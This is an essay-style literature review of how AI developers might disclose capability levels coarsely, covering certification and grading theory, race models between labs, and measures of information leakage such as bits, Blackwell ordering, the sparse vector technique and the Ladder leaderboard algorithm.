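Pass-fail certification beats exact grades only when applying is very burdensome. An ordinary testing fee might not be enough of a burden, but letting inspectors see a secret model could be.

Harbaugh and Rasmusen prove that, for any distribution of quality, either pass-fail or honors grading is best for informing the public, and exact grading never is. Pass-fail can be better than honors when low quality is more common than high quality. When high quality is more common, pass-fail can attract applicants even if applying costs so much that nobody would apply for an exact grade.

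The honors scheme publishes exact scores only for the strongest results, so it poorly suits a developer that wants to hide the size of its lead. Kolotilin and colleagues found that the best rule for a sender with an S-shaped payoff instead reveals weak results and pools strong ones. A certifier working for the public and one working for the developer could therefore both choose coarse grades but disagree about which results to pool.

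Asseyer and Weksler reach a related result for sellers who don't initially know their own quality and who value keeping a better product more. A profit-seeking certifier chooses a precise test and a fee at which only some sellers take it. Sellers with bad results can then hide them and pass as untested, as in Dye's model, which makes the test more attractive. A regulator who wants buyers to know more can merge the worst grades into one. This makes the bottom grade less damaging, so the certifier does best by selling to everyone, and unravelling then leads all sellers to disclose.

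Asseyer and Weksler note that only about half of American municipal bonds have a credit rating, which uses a scale of around 20 steps, while the much coarser Energy Star label covers 96% of the American dishwasher market. These figures fit their theory, but bonds and dishwashers differ in too many other ways for the comparison to test it.

### Hidden failures

A certificate can also mean less than it appears to if the developer tried for a better one and failed. *Fear of Rejection?* (Farhi, Lerner and Tirole, 2008) considers sellers who can apply to a strict certifier, which passes only high quality, or a lenient one, which also passes acceptable quality. The strict certifier keeps rejections secret.

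For example, suppose high quality is worth 100, acceptable quality is worth 40, and sellers think the two are equally likely. Applying to a second certifier delays the sale and costs 20% of its value. If every seller goes straight to the lenient certifier, buyers pay the average, 70. A seller who secretly tries the strict certifier first gets 100 half the time. The other half, the seller gets the lenient certificate and sells for 70, which is worth 56 after the delay. That averages 78, which is more than 70, so every seller has a reason to try the strict certifier first.

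Buyers then realise that a lenient certificate means the seller has failed the strict test, and they pay only 40 for the product. Sellers average 66, which is less than if none had tried the strict certifier. If rejections were public, trying the strict certifier first would bring 66 instead of 78, so everyone would go straight to the lenient one and sell for 70. Buyers would know about failed attempts but would no longer learn which products were high quality. Farhi and colleagues conclude that transparency rules benefit sellers but don't always benefit buyers.

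They also find that certifiers won't adopt such transparency voluntarily, whether or not they compete, because secrecy attracts applicants. They cite the US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2008 observation that a rating agency might leave an unwelcome rating unpublished and collect a "break-up fee" from the issuer.

A rival told that a model has passed a modest threshold would likewise have to ask whether the developer has tried a higher one. The answer depends partly on who decides when testing happens and what the public hears about it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) discusses reviews in which independent evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents. The options it lists include reviews held only at the developer's discretion and reviews that the public learns nothing about. A developer that could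 choose both could hide its failures. The paper recommends continuous reviews and detailed public reports at least every quarter. Its proposals concern safety practices and model alignment rather than capability levels, but a capability certifier would face the same choices.

### Bribes and independence

A certifier may also take bribes to give good grades. Pollrich and Wagner (2013), in *Informational opacity and honest certification*, argue that less precise grades can help prevent this. In their model, a certifier gains immediately from accepting a bribe, but if buyers catch a false grade, they stop trusting the certifier and it loses all its future income.

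Pollrich and Wagner find that a certifier that cares enough about the future can be trusted with accurate grades, while one that cares somewhat less can be trusted only with less precise ones. Less precise grades make bribes less valuable. Suppose half of the products are worth 100 and the rest are worth nothing. If grades are accurate, a bribe can raise the price of a worthless product from 0 to 100. If the certifier instead gives its top grade to only half of the good products and a lower grade to everything else, a third of the products with the lower grade are good, so they sell for 33. A bribe can then add at most 67, so the certifier is less tempted and buyers have more reason to trust it.

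The model allows only two quality levels, so it leaves out a weakness of thresholds, which is that they make small lies across the pass mark more valuable. With a pass mark of 50 on the 0-to-100 scale, a developer at 49 can raise the rival's estimate from 25 to 75 by overstating its level by one point, and a rival that later learns the level only roughly would struggle to catch the lie. Thresholds do make large lies less valuable, because a bribe can raise the estimate by at most 50 points, compared with up to 100 under exact scores.

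AI evaluators can also depend on developers without taking bribes. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues that third-party assessments benefit from "a lack of commercial and contractual entanglement" with developers, but says evaluators also need access to the models and permission to test them. An evaluator that expects to lose access after a harsh report has the reverse of the incentive Pollrich and Wagner describe, because its future work depends on pleasing the developer.

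*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) presents independent auditors as a counterweight to developers that judge whether their own systems are too risky while also pursuing capability, speed and market position. Charnock and colleagues propose giving developers only a narrow right to redact sensitive information and having evaluators state whether the redactions matter to their conclusions. Such a statement could make a coarse report easier to believe, because readers would know whether the missing details might change its meaning.

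### Tests that developers can game

A developer can mislead even an honest certifier by manipulating what the certifier measures. *Test Design under Falsification* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2022) gives the example of cars fitted with "defeat devices", which reduced emissions only during official tests. An AI developer might similarly train a model on material that closely resembles the test.

In their model, falsifying a result costs more the further it is from the truth, and the best test allows for falsification by setting a stricter standard than the one it is meant to enforce. Suppose the rival wants to concede only to developers at 60 or above, a concession is worth 1 to the developer, and each point of exaggeration costs 0.05. The certifier sets the pass mark at 80. A developer at 60 must spend exactly 1 to reach it and is just willing to, while a weaker developer would have to spend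 more than the concession is worth. Developers between 60 and 80 inflate their scores and pass, so a rival that understands the test interprets the label "above 80" as "above 60".

If each point of exaggeration reduces a developer's payoff by 0.02, even a pass mark of 100 won't deter every developer below 60. A developer at 55 would lose 0.9 by exaggerating its score to 100, but would gain a concession worth 1. The best test gives this developer a 10% chance of passing if it reports honestly, which makes honesty as good as cheating. Because some developers below 60 pass, the label is less reliable. If exaggeration reduces the payoff even less, the test must also sometimes fail developers that deserve to pass.

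Perez-Richet and Skreta find that detecting falsification improves the test, and helps most when falsifying takes few resources. If it takes none, the rival can learn something useful from the test only if falsification can be detected. To take full advantage of detection, the certifier needs more than the two grades of a pass-fail label, so that a result can lose value gradually as the evidence of cheating grows.

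## Race models: what a rival infers from a coarse announcement

In most disclosure models, a sender always gains by looking stronger. An AI developer might gain from looking strong to investors and defenders but lose if the same announcement makes a rival speed up. Race models include the rival's response. In some, a rival that learns it is behind gives up, and in others it works harder.

### Announcements with two audiences

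Wagenhofer (1990), in *Voluntary disclosure with a strategic opponent*, studied a firm whose announcements reach both investors and an opponent, such as a competitor. Suijs (1999), in *Costly Disclosures in a Voluntary Disclosure Model with an Opponent*, restates the model. The firm can publish exactly what it knows or stay silent, but it can't lie. It wants investors to value it highly, but if the opponent believes the firm's value has reached a certain level, the opponent takes an action that harms the firm.

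On the 0-to-100 scale, suppose that investors value a developer at its expected capability level. A rival speeds up if it expects that level to be at least 70, and this lowers the developer's payoff by 50 points. In one equilibrium, developers below 40 and developers between 70 and 90 stay silent, and all the others publish. The silent developers average 40, so the rival doesn't react to silence. A developer at 75 stays silent and is valued at 40, because publishing would leave it with 75 − 50 = 25. A developer at 95 publishes, because it keeps 45 even after the rival speeds up. A developer at 50 also publishes, because it gets 50 instead of 40 and the rival doesn't speed up.

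Silence doesn't unravel into full disclosure in this equilibrium because a fairly strong developer is content to let the rival mistake it for a weak one. But full disclosure is always an equilibrium too. Partial disclosure is possible only for some combinations of the rival's threshold and the harm the rival can do.

Suijs adds a fixed cost of publishing, which rules out full disclosure and can produce a different pattern. If publishing costs 10 points and the rival speeds up once it expects a level of only 20, there can be an outcome in which only developers between 20 and 40 stay silent. The rival then speeds up in response to silence, so the weakest developers bear the cost of publishing to prove that they aren't worth chasing.

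### Revealing part of an invention

A firm can also reveal part of what it has. Anton and Yao (2004), in *Little patents and big secrets*, consider a firm that has found a cheaper way to make a product. Only the firm knows how much cheaper, and it chooses how much of the know-how to reveal and whether to patent it. Its competitor can then copy whatever the firm revealed, at the risk of paying damages if there is a patent. Both then decide how much to produce. A competitor that believes it faces a low-cost producer will produce less, so the firm gains by proving that its costs are low.

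Anton and Yao find that firms patent small inventions and reveal them in full, and competitors don't copy them. With larger inventions, firms reveal part and keep the rest secret. A competitor copies the revealed part, and the damages it expects to pay work like a licence fee. If patents offer weak protection, firms don't patent the largest inventions and rely mostly on secrecy.

In the equilibria that Anton and Yao study, firms with inventions of different sizes make different disclosure choices, so a competitor can work out a firm's full cost advantage from the part of the invention it sees, even though the rest of the method stays secret. An AI developer that published a demonstration without the method might likewise reveal how strong its model was, if its choice of demonstration depended on that strength. A threshold report hides more about the model's strength, provided that developers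 well above the threshold disclose no more than those just above it.

### When news of progress discourages a rival

Kocourek's *Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race* (2021) models two firms that each need two breakthroughs to win a patent. A firm can prove it has made the first one without revealing how. One of the paper's examples is a video Samsung published of its folding phone. Each firm chooses how hard to work, and every extra unit of effort costs more than the last.

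Kocourek first solves the case in which both firms see each other's progress. If neither firm discounts the future, his equations imply that a firm with no breakthrough cuts its effort by 30% when its rival makes one and pulls ahead, while a firm that already has a breakthrough raises its effort by 76% when its rival draws level.

When progress is private, a firm with a breakthrough has to guess which kind of rival it faces. Kocourek finds numerically that the firm reveals its breakthrough at once only if research is hard, because the rival is likely to stay behind for a long time. If research is easy, the firm never reveals, because it expects the rival to catch up soon. At intermediate difficulty, each firm would rather the other revealed first, and they randomise over when to reveal. After one firm has revealed, the other keeps its own progress secret for good, because the news would only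 make the first firm work harder. At every level of difficulty, firms expect to do better when they can choose whether to reveal than when they are forced to reveal or prevented from doing so.

Kocourek's firms give rivals no technical help when they reveal. *Strategic Disclosure of Intermediate Research Results* (Gill, 2004) allows for such help. A leader has an intermediate result, and a follower will soon have its own. Each then decides whether to pay for final development. By publishing, the leader shows that it is committed to finishing, which may make the follower quit. But the follower can also use the published result to improve its own result.

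An example shows how these effects compare. Intermediate results are scored from 0 to 100, and a finished product is worth, on average, the midpoint between its intermediate result and 100. Development costs 60, and competition reduces a product's value by 20%. A follower that expects to be alone in the market continues if its result is at least 20. If it knows the leader is continuing, it needs a result of at least 50.

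If the follower closes half the gap to any better result the leader publishes, a leader who publishes a result of 55 makes followers between 20 and 45 quit, although they would have continued alone. If the leader publishes a result of 80, even a follower at 20 improves to 50 and continues, so publishing deters nobody who would have continued alone. Gill finds that when competition is weak and development costs are moderate, leaders publish fairly good results but keep very good ones secret, unless the follower can learn little from them. When competition is strong and costs are moderate, leaders never publish, because the follower already assumes they are continuing.

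In Gill's model, the leader can publish either its exact result or nothing. How much the follower learns depends partly on how much detail the leader must release to be believed. A verified pass on a threshold might therefore suit a leader with a very good result, because it would show commitment while giving the follower less to copy.

A rival may also change direction when it hears the news. *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races* (Kim and Poggi, 2025) studies firms that can develop a product with an old technology or first look for a faster one. For example, development might take an average of five years with the old technology and one year with the new one, which takes an average of two and a half years to find. Looking for the new technology first is faster on average. But once one firm has it, its rival has a 14% chance of winning if it keeps looking, compared with 17% if it switches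 to the old technology.

A firm that knew its rival had the new technology would stop searching for it and switch to another approach. Otherwise it would keep searching, so the rival may prefer to say nothing. A vague announcement would be no safer for the rival than a detailed one in this case, because the firm needs to know only that its rival has made the discovery. Kim and Poggi find that firms conceal even discoveries they could patent and license if the prize is large and a rival that made the same discovery independently could probably keep using it.

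### A safety warning that also signals progress

In these models, firms disclose to influence investors or competitors, but the laboratory in Ding's model discloses to get defenders to act. It tests an AI model and may find verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability. If it publishes a warning, defenders reduce the danger. Like a pass on a threshold test, the warning proves only that the danger is real.

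A rival still learns something about the laboratory's progress, because advanced laboratories find dangers more often. A laboratory is "advanced" if it has reached a technical milestone but a rival could still catch up. In Ding's numerical example, one evaluation in five finds a danger. Of the laboratories that find one, 70% are advanced, compared with 10% of those that don't.

The rival can keep to its planned schedule or speed up. By speeding up, it gains 10 if the laboratory is advanced and nothing otherwise. It also loses 3, or 6 if the danger is real, because rushing is then riskier. Before any news, the rival would lose 1.4 on average by speeding up. After a warning confirms the danger, the rival gains by speeding up only if the laboratory is more than 60% likely to be advanced.

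A laboratory that publishes a warning earns a return *b*, which includes the benefit of the defenders' work and any outside reward. Publishing also has a cost, for tasks such as independent validation and removing sensitive details, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 12. If the rival speeds up, an advanced laboratory loses 3 and any other laboratory loses 1. A laboratory therefore publishes a warning if the cost is no more than *b* minus its expected loss from the rival speeding up.

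With a return of 4, advanced and other laboratories would warn equally often if the rival never responded. A warning would then imply a 70% chance that the laboratory was advanced, and the rival would want to speed up. If the rival always responded, only 8% of advanced laboratories with a finding would warn, compared with 25% of the others. The chance that a laboratory that warned was advanced would then be only 44%, and the rival would not want to speed up.

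The equilibrium lies between these cases. The rival speeds up after 60.61% of warnings. Among laboratories with a finding, 18.18% of advanced ones and 28.28% of less advanced ones report it. The rival's posterior after a warning is then exactly 60%, so it is indifferent between speeding up and not. With the same evidence and a publishing cost of 3, an advanced laboratory stays silent and a less advanced one publishes. The rival doesn't respond to silence, because most silent laboratories have found nothing.

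In general, the probability *x* that a warning triggers pursuit is:

x = 0 if q ≤ u

x = min{1, b/b†} if q > u, where b† = K_H + (1 − q)u(K_H − K_L)/(q − u)

*q* is the share of advanced laboratories among those with a finding, and *u* is the posterior probability at which the rival becomes willing to speed up. *K_H* and *K_L* are the losses from pursuit for advanced and other laboratories, respectively. In the example, b† is 6.6, and 4/6.6 is 60.61%. The condition q > u means that voluntary warnings provoke pursuit only if a finding picked at random would also provoke it.

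Because laboratories can choose to stay silent, a voluntary warning is therefore less likely than a compulsory one to make the rival speed up. If every laboratory had to publish its findings, the rival would have a posterior of 70% after a warning and would always speed up. With the accident risks in Ding's example, compulsory warnings would raise the probability of an accident by 0.2 percentage points, even though they would alert defenders to every danger.

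The warning also has to stay coarse. A less advanced laboratory would like to prove that it is less advanced, because the rival would then leave it alone. If it could, the rival would infer that any warning without such proof came from an advanced laboratory, and would respond to it. Ding rules this out by assuming that a warning reveals nothing directly about progress. Kocourek similarly assumes that a firm can't prove it has not made a breakthrough.

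### Rewards and a confidential channel

Suppose a government subsidises warnings to get more of them, raising the return from 4 to 5. If the rival kept responding to 60.61% of warnings, the number of advanced laboratories that warn would grow proportionally more than the number of others. The rival's posterior would rise to about 63%, and it would want to speed up after every warning. In equilibrium, the rival responds to 76% of warnings, which discourages just enough advanced laboratories to bring the posterior back to 60%.

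Below b†, a higher return leads to more warnings and makes each one more likely to trigger pursuit, so doubling the return quadruples the overall probability of pursuit. The accuracy of the warnings and the average capability of their senders stay the same, so an observer who checked only those would see no change. Above b†, the rival always responds, and its posterior begins to rise.

The constant posterior depends on all rivals having the same threshold for speeding up. Ding shows that if their costs differ, a subsidy raises the posterior, but by less than it would if rivals kept responding at the same rate. Pursuit rises whether or not rivals share a threshold.

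The harm from more pursuit can outweigh the benefit of more warnings. In the example, defenders who receive a warning cut the probability of an accident by 3 percentage points, while pursuit adds 4. Warnings therefore reduce risk only if fewer than three quarters of them trigger pursuit. The table shows the results for several returns. Without warnings, the probability of an accident would be 3.6%.

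| Return to a public warning | Warnings that trigger pursuit | Rival's posterior after a warning | Change in accident probability (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 (no subsidy) | 11% | 60% | −0.0202 |
| 2.475 (safest subsidy) | 37.5% | 60% | −0.0394 |
| 4 | 60.61% | 60% | −0.0244 |
| 7 | 100% | 60.87% | +0.0767 |
| 4, with a confidential channel | 8.33% | 60% | −0.1593 |

Ding proves that voluntary warnings always lower accident risk if the laboratory's only return is the reduction in its own risk, because such a laboratory wouldn't warn if it expected pursuit to undo the benefit. The proof no longer applies if the laboratory also earns publicity or a subsidy, or if pursuit endangers people whose losses the laboratory ignores. With a return as low as 0.75, there is also an equilibrium in which nobody warns, because laboratories expect the rival to respond to any warning. Ding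 argues that this equilibrium is less plausible, since less advanced laboratories have the most to gain from warning.

In the last row of the table, laboratories can also warn defenders without the rival knowing. A confidential warning reaches fewer defenders, so it cuts the probability of an accident by 2 points instead of 3 and gives the laboratory a return of 3.75 instead of 4. An advanced laboratory loses 3 if the rival speeds up, so it is indifferent between the two kinds of warning when a public one has an 8.33% chance of making the rival speed up (0.0833 × 3 = 0.25). If the chance were any higher, all advanced laboratories would warn confidentially, and the rival would then have no reason to respond to public warnings.

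About a third of the advanced laboratories that report use the confidential channel, and the rest report publicly. Less advanced laboratories have less to fear from pursuit, so those that report always do so publicly. The rival's posterior after a public warning is still 60%, but far fewer warnings trigger pursuit. Among laboratories with a finding, reporting rises to 31.25% for advanced ones and 32.64% for less advanced ones. As a result, accident probability falls by 0.1593 percentage points instead of 0.0244.

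These figures illustrate how the model works and are not estimates of real risks. The benefit of the confidential channel also depends on the rival never learning of a confidential report. That secrecy may be hard to maintain if many defenders have to act on the report.

### Races with hidden progress

In other models, the safety of a race depends on how much developers know about each other. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and the probability of disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety level. Enmity, *e*, measures how much a team dislikes losing, from 0, where it doesn't care who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

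The table applies the paper's formulas to two teams.

| Probability of disaster | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitter rivals, capability matters a lot (e = 1, μ = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Milder rivals, capability matters little (e = 0.5, μ = 0.5) | 50% | 78% | 67% |

A race is always safest when teams don't know even their own capabilities, but a developer that has tested its model can't return to that state. The realistic choice is between private and public capabilities, and announcements can move a race from the first towards the second. If capabilities are public, the leading team takes only as much risk as it needs to stay ahead of the runner-up, so the wider its lead, the safer it is. If they are private, weaker teams take more risks with safety because they expect to be behind. Neither case exactly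 describes a coarse announcement, since a rival would learn only roughly how wide the gap was. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* compares the same three settings and considers how decisive a small lead is.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* models two firms that choose how fast to advance. In the model, visible progress can help keep both firms slow. Disaster becomes possible when the more capable firm gets ahead of a safety level, which rises at a fixed fraction *g* of the firms' top speed. Both firms can "pace", advancing only as fast as the safety level rises. Each may do so because it expects that breaking away would make the other start racing.

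Each firm sees the other's internal models only after a lag *L*, so a firm that starts racing can build a lead of L(1 − g) before the other responds, where g is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of top speed. If g is one half and the lag is six months, the lead is worth three months of full-speed work. Firms can sustain pacing at any lag if the risk of disaster is high, only below a certain lag if the risk is intermediate, and at no lag if it is low. Racing remains a possible equilibrium at every lag, so transparency makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it.

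The paper doesn't model coarse reports, but they would work like an extra lag. If firms reported only when they entered a new band, and each band took a year to cross at full speed, a firm at the bottom of a band could race for a year before its next report revealed this. With safety advancing at half of top speed, the firm would by then have a six-month lead. Wide bands therefore hide a developer's exact level but make it harder for rivals to trust that the developer is holding back.

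*Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) studies public advice that both an attacker and a defender hear. In one game, four situations are equally likely. If both players know the situation, the defender is certain to win in two of them and the attacker in the other two. The defender wins half the time under either full disclosure or none. If the adviser identifies the two situations that favour the defender but gives the same message in the other two, without revealing which it is, the defender wins 75% of the time.

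This rule groups situations by who can use the information, while a capability threshold groups them by level. A developer following the same rule would publish the findings that help defenders most and pool those that mainly help attackers or rivals. It could do this only if the two kinds could be separated. In a simpler game by Mattsson and colleagues, both sides can use the information equally well. Telling only the defender raises its expected payoff from 1/2 to 3/4, but telling both leaves it at 1/2.

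Being able to prove strength can leave defenders worse off on average. In another of the games, a defender is equally likely to be strong or weak. If the attacker can't tell which, it makes a minor attack, and the defender's payoff is 2. An adviser that wants to help the defender, and can prove its strength, will do so whenever the defender is strong. The attacker then stays away, and the defender gets 3. But the attacker now knows that silence means weakness and responds to it with a major attack, which gives the defender −10. The average payoff falls from 2 to −3.5. The defender would do better if the adviser could commit to staying silent.

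### What decides between deterrence and pursuit

The most important assumption is whether the rival can still catch up, as it can in Ding's model. In Kocourek's model, an unsuccessful firm slows down because it needs two breakthroughs and the leader needs only one. A threshold announcement leaves the rival to guess the size of the gap, so the announcement's effect depends on the rival's position.

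Suppose a rival can close a gap of up to 30 points and speeds up if it has at least an even chance of catching up. The developer announces that its level is "above 70" on a scale of 0 to 100, where all levels are equally likely. A rival at 50 can catch up only if the developer is at 80 or below, so it has a one-in-three chance and gives up. A rival at 60 can catch a developer at up to 90, so it has a two-in-three chance and speeds up. If the developer announced "above 60" instead, the rival at 50 would have an even chance and would speed up too.

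A coarse announcement can help a developer. If its true level is 73, publishing the exact figure would show a rival at 50 that it could catch up. Announcing only "above 70" deters that rival because the developer might be at 95. However, developers above 90 have a reason to publish their exact levels, since that would deter a rival at 60 as well. If they do, developers that announce only "above 70" must be between 70 and 90. The rival at 50 then has an even chance of catching up, so it speeds up.

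The rival's response also depends on how closely the announced capability is tied to general progress. In Ding's example, warnings would not lead the rival to speed up if 60% of the laboratories with a finding were advanced, instead of 70%. A developer that wants to warn defenders without provoking a rival should therefore prefer evidence that less advanced laboratories could also have produced. Warnings would also not lead the rival to speed up if confirming the danger raised its cost of doing so by 4 instead of 3. That increase assumes the rival believes the harm would affect it too, and not only the first developer.

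News that a goal is feasible may encourage even a distant rival. Ding cites a 2026 model by Shao and colleagues in which reaching a milestone shows both that the project is feasible, which encourages rivals, and that the leader is further ahead, which deters them. Firms in that model disclose when the deterrent effect is stronger. OpenAI's response to the mathematics rumour fits the opposite case, in which the news encourages the rival.

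## Measuring how much a threshold answer leaks

A developer choosing between thresholds needs to know how much information each one would reveal, which is usually measured in *bits*. An answer that the listener expected with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits. If the listener thought yes and no were equally likely, either answer carries one bit. An answer the listener thought less likely than that carries more.

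If capability has 100 equally likely levels, an exact score reveals 6.64 bits of information. With a pass mark of 20, a pass reveals 0.32 bits and a fail reveals 2.32. Passes are four times as common as fails, so the average is 0.72 bits. A pass mark of 60 raises the average to 0.97 bits. No single threshold can average more than one bit.

The average can mislead because one answer may reveal much more than the other. A pass mark of 80 also averages 0.72 bits, but with that mark it is the pass that reveals 2.32 bits. A strong developer expects to pass, so it should look at that figure. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) argues that an average suits a channel with many uses, but fits poorly when an adversary sees only one output or a few. As an alternative, it discusses measuring how much an answer improves the adversary's chance of guessing the secret. But that measure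 can't distinguish one pass mark from another, because any single mark raises the average chance of guessing the exact level from 1% to 2%.

The developer meant to reveal some of these bits. If it wanted the rival to know only that its score was above 60, it intended to reveal 1.32 bits. Announcing "above 80" would leak one bit beyond what it intended, and publishing the exact score would leak 5.32 bits beyond it.

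The drop in a rival's uncertainty can be a misleading measure of how much an announcement leaks. *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow* (Soares, Alvim and Fernandes, 2025) reviews an example of this, which can be adapted to AI. Suppose a rival is 7/8 sure that a developer has nothing special, and gives a 1/16 chance each to a strong model and a very strong one. An announcement then rules out "nothing special". The rival's uncertainty, measured as entropy, rises from 0.67 bits to 1, because the two remaining possibilities are equally likely. By this measure the announcement leaked −0.33 bits, although the rival has learned the most important fact. The log₂(1/p) formula, with p = 1/8, gives 3 bits, which is more sensible.

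### What the rival does with the answer

Even a sound count of bits does not measure harm. Frankel and Kamenica (2019), in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, define the value of a piece of news by its effect on a decision. This value is the listener's expected payoff from the best action under the new belief, minus the payoff the listener would now expect from the action they had planned. News that doesn't change the action therefore has no value. If a listener acts once the probability reaches 0.5, moving from 0.49 to 0.9 is worth a great deal, while moving from 0.51 to 0.9 is worth nothing.

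The table applies this to the rival in the 0-to-100 example, with the same payoffs as before. The rival concedes only if it expects a level of at least 60.

| Report | Average bits | Bits in a pass | Average value to the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass mark of 20 | 0.72 | 0.32 | 0 |
| Pass mark of 60 | 0.97 | 1.32 | 8 |
| Pass mark of 80 | 0.72 | 2.32 | 6 |
| Exact score | 6.64 | – | 8 |

Pass marks of 20 and 80 carry the same number of bits on average, but only the mark of 80 helps this rival. The exact score carries almost seven times as many bits as a pass mark of 60 but is no more useful to the rival.

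The developer's loss is another separate quantity, because it depends on how the rival's new action affects the developer. In Ding's example, a rival that knows a danger is real speeds up once it is more than 60% sure that the laboratory is advanced. News that raises the rival's confidence from 59% to 61% therefore harms the developer, while a further rise to 99% adds no harm.

A developer rarely knows which decision its rival faces, but some disclosures are more informative than others whatever the decision. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, calls one source of evidence more informative than another if a person who has it can do at least as well in every decision problem. QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* gives an equivalent condition, that someone with the first source could generate the second from it, adding randomness if necessary. Anyone who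 knows the exact score can work out whether it is above 60, so the score is more informative than the threshold answer. For the same reason, splitting a band in two never gives a rival less information.

Two different thresholds can't be ranked this way. A developer that passes at 20 may pass or fail at 60, and one that fails at 60 may pass or fail at 20, so neither result always determines the other. Which one helps a rival more depends on the rival. Blackwell also shows that a ranking still holds when the listener adds independent evidence. Evidence from a rival's spies may make a coarse report more useful than it looked, but not more useful than the finer report it came from, combined with the same evidence.

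### How answers add up

Seven well-chosen yes-or-no questions are enough to find one level among 100, because each can halve the range and seven halvings separate up to 128 possibilities. For a developer at level 73, the answers to "above 50?", "above 75?" and "above 63?" narrow the range to levels 64 to 75. A rival can't question a developer this way, but regulators, customers and industry frameworks may each use a different threshold, and the rival can read all the answers.

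Thresholds fixed in advance leak less together than the sum of what each leaks alone. For thresholds at 20, 40, 60 and 80, the separate averages add up to 3.39 bits, but the four answers together leak an average of only 2.32 bits. The answers overlap because a developer that passes 60 has also passed 20 and 40, so together they show only which of five bands the score falls in.

A threshold answer about one field also reveals something about other fields, since models that are strong in one tend to be strong in others. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many*, studied 96 model configurations on a public leaderboard, all with scores on the same twelve benchmarks. Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79. At that correlation, if scores follow a joint normal distribution, a model above the median on one benchmark has about an 80% chance of being above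 the median on another. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) similarly found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation among 156 language models on ten benchmarks.

Several passes can be harmful together even if each would be harmless alone. Suppose a rival thinks a developer is equally likely to be generally advanced or not. An advanced developer passes the threshold in any given field 60% of the time and any other developer 30% of the time, independently across fields. Each pass doubles the odds that the developer is advanced, so the rival's probability rises from 50% to 67% after one pass, 80% after two and 89% after three. If the rival speeds up its own development once the probability reaches 75%, it would react to two passes together but not to either one alone.

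These correlations probably overstate what a rival can infer about a close competitor. They arise partly because newer models are better at everything, and the rival already knows the developer is at the frontier. In a three-factor analysis, Zhu finds that the main factor's share of the common variation falls from 74.5% to 59.6% after adjusting for release date. Some models are also specialists. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) finds that a single capability number predicts most scores well, but it cites an analysis in which a second component distinguishes models that are strong at coding and weak at vision and mathematics. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), one coding benchmark and one test of hard general knowledge have a correlation of only 0.04, though such pairs could be included with as few as five models. These are all general benchmarks, and thresholds for dangerous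 capabilities might be more or less closely related.

### The sparse vector technique

Managers of confidential databases have a similar problem, because somebody can keep asking questions whose answers are harmless individually but revealing together. *Differential privacy* is a guarantee that changing one person's record changes the probability of any output by at most a factor of e^ε, where ε is a small number. The ε values of successive answers add up, so a manager can set a total in advance and treat it as a budget.

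*Understanding the Sparse Vector Technique for Differential Privacy* (Lyu, Su and Li, 2016) analyses a method that makes the budget last much longer when most answers fall below a threshold. The manager adds random noise to the threshold once, adds fresh noise to each true answer, and reports only whether the noisy answer is above or below the noisy threshold. Only "above" answers use up the budget, and the manager stops after a preset number of them.

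Extra "below" answers don't increase the leakage because they all share one noisy threshold. If changing a record moves every true answer by at most 1, raising the threshold by 1 offsets the change for every question, and the noise makes the higher threshold nearly as likely as the original. The same argument would work for a run of "above" answers, but not for a sequence containing both kinds, so one kind has to add to the leakage, and it makes sense to choose the rarer. *The Sparse Vector Technique, Revisited* (2020) reports that the amount of data needed grows roughly with the square root of the number of "above" answers and only with the logarithm of the total number of questions. *On Differentially Private Mechanisms for Linear Regression* (2026) describes the problem as one where the questioner may choose each question and threshold based on earlier answers, as long as few answers are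 "above".

The method is easy to get wrong. Lyu and colleagues compare six versions, including their own, and find that four don't give the privacy claimed for them. One publishes the noisy value instead of the word "above", and two set no limit on the number of "above" answers.

A developer could use the budget by deciding in advance how many "crossed" announcements to allow. The noise would be harder to use, because a randomised threshold would sometimes lead the developer to announce a dangerous capability that its model didn't have, or keep quiet about one that it did, which defeats the purpose of a warning. Without noise, "below" answers also use up some of the budget. "Below 95" leaks only 0.07 bits, but "below 20" leaks 2.32.

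The guarantee is also designed to hide small differences, such as one record among thousands, but a developer wants to hide large ones. If ε is 0.1 and one point of capability is treated as one record, a one-point difference changes the probability of any set of announcements by at most 11%. A 20-point difference can change it sevenfold. The saving comes from long streams of unforeseen questions, but a developer with a published framework has a short list of questions that it wrote itself.

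### The Ladder

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) studies machine learning competitions in which entrants submit predictions repeatedly and see a score each time. These scores gradually reveal the hidden answers. In one attack, an entrant submits many random lists of answers, keeps those that score above one half, and submits their majority vote. Blum and Hardt tried this on a leaderboard that had 4,000 hidden answers and worked like those on Kaggle, a competition platform. The public score rose well above one half, but the final entry did no better than guessing on fresh data. Rounding the scores is a weak defence, because their proof that the attack works covers scores rounded as coarsely as 1.6 percentage points.

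Blum and Hardt's algorithm, the Ladder, publishes a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a clear margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score. Under the same attack, the Ladder's scores were only slightly inflated, and on 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle contest it produced nearly the same ranking as the original leaderboard. Blum and Hardt conclude that the size of the margin matters more than the precision of the score, because it controls how often a new score is published.

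With scores between 0 and 1 and a step of η, t submissions provably reveal at most (1/η + 2) log₂(4t/η) bits. For a step of 0.05 and 1,000 submissions, that is 358 bits, whereas rounding every score to the same step could reveal about 4,400. For ten submissions the bound is 212 bits, but ten rounded scores can reveal at most 44, so the bound is not useful for a handful of announcements.

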